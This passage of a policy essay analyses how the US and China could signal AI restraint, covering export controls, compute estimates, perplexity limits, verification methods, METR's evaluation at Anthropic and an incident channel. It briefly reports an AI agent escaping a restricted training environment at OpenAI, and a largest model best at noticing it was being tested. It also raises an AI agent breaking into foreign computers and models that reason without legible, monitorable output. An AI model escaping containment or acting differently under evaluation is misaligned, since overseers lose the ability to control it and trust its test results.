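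| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its promise | Assets left with a third party |

Some of the examples come from research on how states show they are willing to fight. Showing peaceful intentions is harder. A simplified version of the model in the paper's appendices illustrates this. Suppose a preventive war would do 3 units of damage to each country. An aggressive United States would gain 10 units from dominating China, while a restrained one would gain nothing. China will attack unless the United States first makes a visible sacrifice.

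A restrained United States would sacrifice up to 3 units to avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 13, because it would avoid the war and then gain 10 by exploiting China. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so making a sacrifice can't show that the United States is restrained. Instalment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

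A penalty that applies only to trampling works better. If the penalty is greater than 10, even an aggressive United States has no reason to trample China, so China no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces, even though it still can't tell.

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to setting such a penalty. The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold after AI has made the United States much stronger. A fine that looks huge now might be trivial to a far richer country, and other states might no longer be able to collect it. The type-shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders find they like having power.

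The type-shift problem matters if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. Suppose China would lose 3 in a preventive war and 30 if the United States trampled it. China would then do better to attack if it saw more than a 10% chance that a restrained United States would later become aggressive.

The other way to reassure a rival is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for trampling, or that refuse to help with it even when their operators ask. If China could be sure of such a guarantee, it would not have to trust American intentions. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and China would have to rule out secret systems. Even a harmless model might produce research with military uses, or help build a successor without the same limits.

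For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, including regular diplomacy, more congressional control over first strikes, and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They also discuss more speculative ideas, such as building weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or keeping many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

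They think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts either point, because modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

### What carries over to slower development?

The power-shift problem applies to China as soon as Washington loosens its controls, because good behaviour during a chip shortage is weak evidence of what China would do with plenty of chips. The type-shift problem applies to both China and the United States, and to companies that might replace a cautious chief executive.

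The warning about sacrifices also applies here. A state that wants to win the race may gain more from its rival's slowdown than a state content to go slowly would, so it may be willing to fake restraint for a while. But unlike a fixed payment, a slowdown hurts the ambitious state more, and the harm grows the longer it lasts.

Suppose a restrained state loses 1 for each quarter it slows training, an ambitious state loses 4, and the ambitious state would gain 10 by tricking its rival into slowing down. The trick would be worthwhile if it took two quarters, for a loss of 8, but not if it took three, for a loss of 12. The restrained state could therefore prove its restraint by slowing for three quarters, provided it valued a joint slowdown at more than the 3 it would lose. This works only if the state has capacity to spare.

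Slower development is also easier to trust because a rival can often respond if the slowdown ends. By contrast, it might be too late to punish a country that breaks a promise after gaining a decisive advantage. In Gan's main example, a leader that stops has 12 months before a follower six months behind catches up. The follower takes that long because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Washington would not have to trust China's intentions indefinitely, as long as it could detect a change well within those 12 months.

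### Do controls help or hinder cooperation?

Anthropic argues that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, and it would like a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would relieve that pressure in the United States and give Washington something to bargain with.

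Gan's model supports part of this argument. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret training effort would therefore reach the frontier faster each year, and in the main example the agreement is worth keeping for only about 19 months. A smaller Chinese stock of chips would make it last longer.

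But the model assumes that a joint pause benefits both countries and preserves their relative positions. China may not want to stay behind. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm a country might suffer by showing a rival its data centres. The model therefore gives a reason for the United States to prefer an agreement made from a strong lead, but it doesn't show whether China would accept one.

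*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticises an earlier version of the argument, made in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead, use some of its lead to work on safety, and then organise an international safety regime. His plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that an American government with a decisive lead would still want to share control. A longer lead gives the United States more room to slow down, but China more reason to fear the United States.

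Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead over China first and expects better talks afterwards. The controls would tighten in the meantime, so Chinese restraint in training would be harder to see than it is now.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether the controls can secure such a lead, arguing that smuggling and more efficient algorithms keep chips from being a permanent chokepoint, and that countries also benefit from spreading AI widely. It says little about bargaining with China, but it criticizes inconsistent American policy, which matters for that bargaining. In April 2026 the Trump administration was allowing H200 sales while Congress was advancing bills to tighten controls. Beijing has little reason to offer restraint in exchange for looser controls if it thinks Washington will loosen them anyway for commercial reasons, or tighten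 them whatever China does.

Paul Triolo goes further in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, where he argues that American controls block an international safety regime because no such regime can work without China. Blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend conferences, and talk of a winner-takes-all race makes both governments less willing to slow down.

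The record since the controls began does not support the strongest version of this view. In November 2024, with two rounds of broad controls in force, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Presidents Trump and Xi announced their dialogue on AI risks in September 2026. But neither step required either country to train smaller models or give up computing power. Controls have evidently not prevented all cooperation, but they may have limited it to matters where neither side had to give up much.

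### When ambiguity leads to controls

The controls make China's intentions harder to read, but uncertainty about those intentions also helped cause the controls. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), studies "distinguishability", or how easily one state can tell whether another is using a technology for civilian or military purposes. When this is hard, a worried state may treat all uses as military, and a peaceful state struggles to prove that its uses are civilian.

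Kot argues that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. It falls when private companies answer to the state and when civilian and military industries work closely together. After China violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Washington tried to sell it civilian technology while keeping that technology from the army. As Xi brought companies and the armed forces closer to the party-state, American officials found the distinction between civilian and military users harder to maintain.

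Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712. That increase made up about two-thirds of all Chinese additions to the list in that period. Officials could not investigate every company, and new companies could replace the ones they listed. Kot interprets the countrywide rules of October 2022 as a response to that difficulty.

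This suggests a vicious circle in which uncertainty about how China uses chips leads to broad controls, which make it harder to judge how fast China wants to develop AI. It also suggests that slower training might not address Washington's main worry, since the Chinese army could use a modest model. China might reassure American officials more by keeping its leading AI companies away from military contracts.

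Open models would make the separation between civilian AI developers and the military hard to see. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has been using DeepSeek's models, while The Cairo Review's essay describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Both could be right, since an army can download an open model without the developer's help.

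Kot acknowledges that the thesis rests on a single case and leaves out how China sees the United States. Hostility might also explain both why Americans fear that Chinese companies serve the army and why they restrict trade with them. After China entered the Korean War, the United States embargoed all trade with it without trying to separate civilian goods from military ones. If hostility matters most, a clearer division between Chinese companies and the army would do less to change American policy.

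### Loosening controls as a test

Yoder's model of retrenchment suggests that Washington could learn what China wants by lifting some controls, at the risk of helping a rival that wants to race. In Gan's example, giving the follower as much computing power as the leader would cut the leader's time to respond by more than seven months.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that China would hold back. A test is then worthwhile only if the benefit of discovering restraint is more than four times the damage done if China races. Washington could make a test easier to justify by limiting that damage.

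Washington might start by selling chips for inference, which the essay in The Cairo Review proposes as a possible confidence-building measure. This would be safer than selling the best training chips, but less informative. Extra inference chips raise China's training capacity only indirectly, when companies move other chips from serving users to training, so if training did not speed up, Washington would learn little about what China would do with a large supply of training chips.

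Renting computing power to Chinese companies would be a better test than selling them chips, because Washington could end the access later. Under the November 2026 rule, Washington could license a developer to rent about 2,250 H100s, three times the threshold, on condition that the developer kept to an agreed limit on training. That is slightly more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. The developer would lose access if it broke the limit, much as the United States would lose its overseas chips in Patell and Guest's proposal. But it would keep any model it had already trained, and its conduct would be better evidence about the company than about Beijing.

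A short test would also be easy to pass, because a China that wanted to race might behave well until Washington trusted it with more chips. Washington would have to continue the test until an ambitious rival would have lost more by behaving well than it expected to gain. Beijing would have to accept the offer too, which it mostly did not do with the H200.

### When signalling fails and when it survives

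If a country is already at its capacity ceiling, slower training alone can't signal restraint. A country with spare capacity can't signal restraint either if showing that capacity would expose suppliers that its rival would cut off. A slowdown by the leading country is unlikely to persuade its rival if it comes with new limits on that rival. If either government would prefer to race even if its rival stopped, no signal will get both to hold back.

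A country can still signal restraint under export controls if it holds back on something that a chip shortage does not prevent, such as publishing a dangerous model or using AI in cyberattacks. Its rival must be able to see the choice and doubt that profit or self-reliance explains it. A country that is racing should also lose more by making the same choice than it could gain by pretending to show restraint. The leading country meets the first condition more easily because it visibly has capacity to spare, but its restraint must not also weaken its rival.

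Such signals may not sustain restraint for long. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification and mutual assurance. A country could withhold one hacking model without a treaty, but would find it much harder to stop training larger models for years if it could not inspect its rival's data centres.

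## What evidence could separate choice from constraint?

When a model comes out late or performs modestly, its developer may have been cautious, short of chips, busy with something more profitable, or unable to make the model work. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider needs evidence that one of them predicts and the others don't.

### Facts that fit one explanation better than the rest

The table compares what an outsider would expect to see from a slow developer under each explanation. Commercial choice is also a form of restraint, but it has its own column because it predicts different behaviour.

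| What outsiders might observe | Cautious restraint | Chip shortage | Commercial choice | Technical failure | How easy to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing chips | Some sit idle or move to safety research | All are busy | Many move to paying customers | Many repeat failed runs | Easy from abroad, hard in front of inspectors |
| Chip purchases | Turns down chips suited to training | Pays a premium, rents abroad or smuggles | Buys chips suited to serving users | Keeps buying | Hard, because the developer loses the use of the chips |
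| Hiring | More safety researchers | More engineers who cut training costs | More sales and product staff | New research leaders | Easy |
| Chip prices at home | Little pressure | Well above prices abroad | Follow customer demand | Little change | Hard, because many buyers set them |
| Staff testimony | Managers told them to stop | They waited for chips | Managers moved them to products | The model didn't work | Easy for one person, harder for many |
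| A limit announced beforehand | Stops at the limit | Stops where the chips run out | Stops where the profit does | Stops where the fault appears | Easy if the limit is out of reach, hard otherwise |
| Pace after a constraint loosens | Stays the same | Rises | Follows demand | Stays slow until someone fixes the fault | Possible for a while |

Some invented numbers illustrate how much these facts differ in value as evidence. Suppose an observer gives each of the four explanations a 25% chance, then learns that the developer has hired more safety researchers. If 50% of cautious developers would do that, compared with 30% of those short of chips and 40% of each of the other two kinds, the chance that caution is the explanation rises only to 31%.

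Refusing chips is more informative. If 40% of cautious developers would turn down chips suited to training, compared with 2% of those short of chips and 20% of the others, a refusal raises the chance that the developer is cautious to 49% and lowers the chance that it is short of chips to 2%. The observer could become fairly confident of caution if the developer had also named a limit in advance and stopped there. If 60% of cautious developers would do that, compared with 5% of those short of chips and 10% of the others, the chance of caution rises to 85%. This assumes that the two facts are independent, but a government trying to fake restraint would fake both.

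The table's four explanations also omit self-reliance, the most likely motive for China's refusal of H200s. That refusal rules out an externally imposed shortage of those chips.

If Chinese progress stayed slow after Washington sold China more chips, an observer would need to know what happened to the new chips before attributing the slow progress to caution, weak demand or an unsolved fault.

Chip prices are of little use for judging one company, because they reflect demand across a whole country and a single cautious laboratory would hardly change them. The company's own staff know much more, and researchers who change jobs take that knowledge with them. One former employee may be mistaken or resentful, but ten people questioned separately would be unlikely to give the same false account of why a training run stopped.

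### Counting chips from outside

To estimate China's computing power, analysts usually start by adding up the chips that foreign companies sell to China and those that Chinese factories make, then adjust for undeclared chips.

The adjustments are large. *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a student paper that collects other researchers' estimates, reports that Huawei obtained 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into processors) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company in 2024. That gave Huawei the equivalent of about a million H100s. Smuggled chips are harder to count. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate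 of 140,000.

Estimates of national totals vary as well. Ruiloba Portilla cites a 2025 estimate that China had 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and the United States had 75%. The estimate cited earlier for late 2026 put China at about 10% and the United States at about 70%. Some of the difference may reflect a real change, since American companies were building quickly, but the two estimates also measure different things.

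Electricity supply provides a separate check on the number of chips. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 71,000 of them. If each chip's total were between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the number would be between about 62,000 and 83,000. Satellite images help analysts estimate the power supply, because substations and cooling equipment stand outdoors. They also show when a building is finished, but not whether the halls inside are full. If the building were half empty, the estimate would be twice the true number. Computing capacity also depends on the type of chip, since Huawei's processors do less computation per watt than Nvidia's.

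Suppose an observer divides China's domestic stock of computing power into thirds, as the estimate reported by EconoTimes does, and thinks that the third acquired by evading controls could be as little as half or as much as double that size. If the central estimate of the total stock is 100, this uncertainty alone gives a range of 83 to 133. Even if the central estimate is right, China would have to leave more than 17% of its computing power unused before the observer could be sure that any was idle.

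Electricity meters could narrow estimates of how many chips are in use, since an idle chip uses much less power than a busy one. But meter readings don't show whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' queries, and foreign governments don't usually have access to the meters.

### Fewer operations than outsiders thought

Even with an exact count of chips, an observer would be unsure how good a model those chips could produce. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed figures that Anthropic had previously kept secret. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high.

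The disclosure covers only "most" models. In a discussion of it that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures from public clues, pointed out that this might exclude the largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov still halved an estimate for the earlier Opus 4 models, from the computing power of about 50,000 H100s to that of 25,000. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of two about an American company that sells its models to the public, estimates for a secretive company should have wider margins of error.

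A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months, assuming each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, as it would in a well-run cluster. An H200 is about as fast at raw calculation, so the 600,000 in storage in Hong Kong could in principle do the work in five days. A company that rented only the 750 H100s it could use without triggering the November 2026 rule would need more than ten years.

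This weakens one version of the chip-shortage explanation. Several large Chinese companies could probably gather 32,000 good chips if they gave up other uses for them. A Chinese developer that trains a weaker model than Anthropic's may therefore lack Anthropic's methods rather than the chips for the final run. But finding those methods also takes chips. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a lot of it to run experiments and produce training data. Export controls could hold China back mainly by limiting how many ideas its researchers can test, and outsiders can't observe which experiments a chip shortage prevented.

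Better methods also make growth in training compute a poor measure of pace. The result of a training run depends roughly on the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses them. Nesov guesses that improvements made in 2026 were worth about three times as much computing power. At that rate, a country that froze its training compute for a year would still advance as if it had tripled its compute, and a rival that saw only the compute figure would wrongly conclude that the country was holding back.

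Epoch AI tries to separate the contributions of bigger training runs and better methods by comparing the capabilities of leading models with the computing power used to train them. This comparison depends on accurate estimates of computing power. If the estimates for Anthropic's models were too high, some of the progress that analysts credited to bigger training runs came from better methods.

The same problem affects laws in California and New York, which define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Many of Anthropic's leading models would fall below it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish thought the lower figure would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also admitted that publishing the information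 had a competitive downside, which makes the disclosure more credible than one that only made the company look good.

### Naming a limit before reaching it

If a developer stops and only afterwards says it meant to, there is room for doubt, because it can choose whichever explanation suits the result. It can't do that if it names the stopping point in advance. Suppose a developer could plausibly stop at any of ten levels of capability. Bad luck or a chip shortage would stop it at the announced level only about one time in ten, while a cautious developer would stop there almost every time.

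The limit also has to be one that developers could otherwise exceed. By the measurements given earlier, Chinese developers could stay within a limit set at the current American level for about two to eight months without slowing down, so their compliance would help distinguish choice from constraint only after that.

A developer could show that its restraint was deliberate by showing that it was able to go further. Kaplan notes that pretraining results can forecast how strong a model will be. A developer could therefore train a series of small models, publish the trend and show that a larger run would cross the limit. Outsiders would learn something about its methods but wouldn't need a list of its chips, which might suit a Chinese developer that had smuggled some.

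Vague limits provide little evidence that restraint is deliberate. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The commitment may be sincere, but no outsider could tell when the condition had been met.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China take the lead. Schelling's argument about simple limits supports a full pause, but the fallback would require Washington to judge how determined China is.

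### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

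Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pretraining loss, the figure companies usually record, is the logarithm of perplexity.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute for judging restraint, because it falls when methods improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

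Perplexity could also mislead if used on its own. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, even though the company was improving its models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for good answers. A foreign observer who relied on perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI made no progress from 2023 to late 2025.

This is the first of Kaplan's three objections to a limit based on perplexity alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures he used, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

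| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection matters most for telling real restraint from pretended restraint. A developer pretending to be restrained could easily make its pretraining loss, and therefore its perplexity, look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how it adjusts the model in the last phase of pretraining. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so this wouldn't hurt sales. But to lower its score on a broad set of capability tests, the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results.

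The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. In automated tests of four Claude models that went through later training together, misbehaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest model to 2.67 in the largest. He called the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

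OpenAI had found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, so a limit on loss would address a real danger. Kaplan accepts perplexity as an early warning and would add capability tests, measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside evaluators. That combination would be harder to fake, but rivals would also find it harder to agree on without communicating.

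Companies divide text into different units and test on different material, so their losses aren't on the same scale. It is safer to track one company's losses over time than to compare an American laboratory's with a Chinese one's.

Constantin also notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until someone settles those points, the proposal can't serve as a limit announced in advance.

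Their post did contain another kind of evidence. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. An observer in Beijing who followed only that month's GPT-6 releases would have seen the company moving unusually fast.

### What an evaluator inside can learn

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

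METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If Anthropic had then slowed from 2 to 1.5 times the earlier pace, both rates would have been within that range. An evaluator with access to the company's records might therefore have missed a 25% slowdown, and observers overseas should not expect to do better.

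The evaluators also set out to measure Anthropic's actual pace rather than the fastest pace it could have managed. Records of headcount and training compute would help in estimating the fastest possible pace, but an evaluator would also want to know which training runs the company considered and why it rejected them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee that work. If a company reported that it had moved a tenth of its chips from training to safety work, and evaluators confirmed it, a rival would have evidence of redirected computing power, the kind listed in the first row of the table.

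Outsiders have reason to want a company's public claims confirmed. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, but Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The numbers were close, but the public report sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

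METR had access to evidence that it could not publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

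An American reader who trusts METR can rely on its conclusion without seeing the evidence, but a Chinese official has less reason to. Beijing might accept an evaluator that both governments chose, or a mixed team, but Anthropic would have to reveal more to such a team than it allowed METR to publish.

### Openness that a rival could exploit

A mixed team of evaluators would also face the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) describes. If no level of monitoring exposes cheating without giving the other side a dangerous advantage, rivals keep arming even though each would prefer a deal. The paper found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

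Suppose China's openness is measured from 0 to 100. If Washington needed at least 60 to be confident that China was keeping to a limit, and Beijing felt unsafe above 40, no deal would be possible. A monitoring method that gave Washington the same confidence at 30 would make a deal possible, even if neither government trusted the other more.

Algorithmic progress probably makes it harder to verify AI restraint without revealing how a developer trains its models. When capability came mainly from the size of a training run, inspectors could learn a lot by counting chips, which didn't expose the developer's methods. Now that methods account for so much of the progress, evidence of how fast a developer is advancing often also reveals its techniques. METR ran into this problem with a company that had invited it in.

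### Which verification methods are ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to monitoring, meant to give confidence in compliance while revealing little. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Using several approaches together would create more ways to catch cheating.

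The approaches that rely on people are closest to ready. METR's stay at Anthropic tested access and interviews on a small scale, but Anthropic was a willing host. A government could also promise protection and money to foreign engineers who report secret training runs, although an engineer in China or the United States would take a serious personal risk by accepting.

The technical approaches need more work. Some recent chips have features that protect and certify the computations they run, but designers didn't build those features to withstand a state taking its own chip apart in a laboratory. A separate device could record samples of the traffic between chips, and inspectors could then repeat the matching part of the declared calculation on a machine that both sides trusted. They would learn whether the owner had described the work accurately, without taking away the model. Baker and colleagues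 thought that states could eventually verify rules this way, but some of the equipment did not yet exist and some had never been tested against a determined attempt to cheat it.

All six approaches concern work that uses thousands of advanced chips. If 32,000 H100s could produce a given model in three months, and methods continued to improve threefold a year, about 1,200 would be enough after three years. For this reason, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish better training methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another participant thought that secret projects were now easier than Plan A allows for, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less pessimistic, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need large runs.

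Researchers at MIRI tried to address the same weakness in a 2025 proposal for an international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit research into better methods as well as the size of training runs. Checking a ban on research is much harder than checking a data centre, since a few people with a modest number of chips can do some of that research.

Despite these difficulties, an agreed limit would remove part of the attribution problem. Inspectors would have to establish only whether a country had stayed below the limit, not whether it wanted to exceed it. Motive would matter again only when the agreement ended or the country gained the means to go further.

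### What the incident channel can convey

Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up the AI incident channel, scheduled their AI dialogue for November, and planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the competition over technology as one of the issues the summit left unresolved.

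Such a channel is useful for sudden events. If an American company's AI agent broke into Chinese computers, the US government could quickly say that nobody had ordered an attack. A warning could also help the other country look for the same fault in its own models.

An incident report could occasionally also explain a slowdown. Suppose Washington had told Beijing in September about the agent that escaped at OpenAI, and added that the company had paused training as a result. Beijing would have learned of the pause while it was happening, along with a date and a cause that later events might confirm. That would have been better evidence of choice than anything in OpenAI's release schedule. But the report would also have revealed what OpenAI's agents could do, so Washington might have preferred not to send it.

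Most restraint produces no incident to report, and the channel's announced purpose would not require Beijing to tell Washington about a private limit on training. Neither government announced that it would share figures on chips, training runs or research spending. Officials could still use the channel to say that a pause was deliberate, but a country short of chips could send the same message just as easily.
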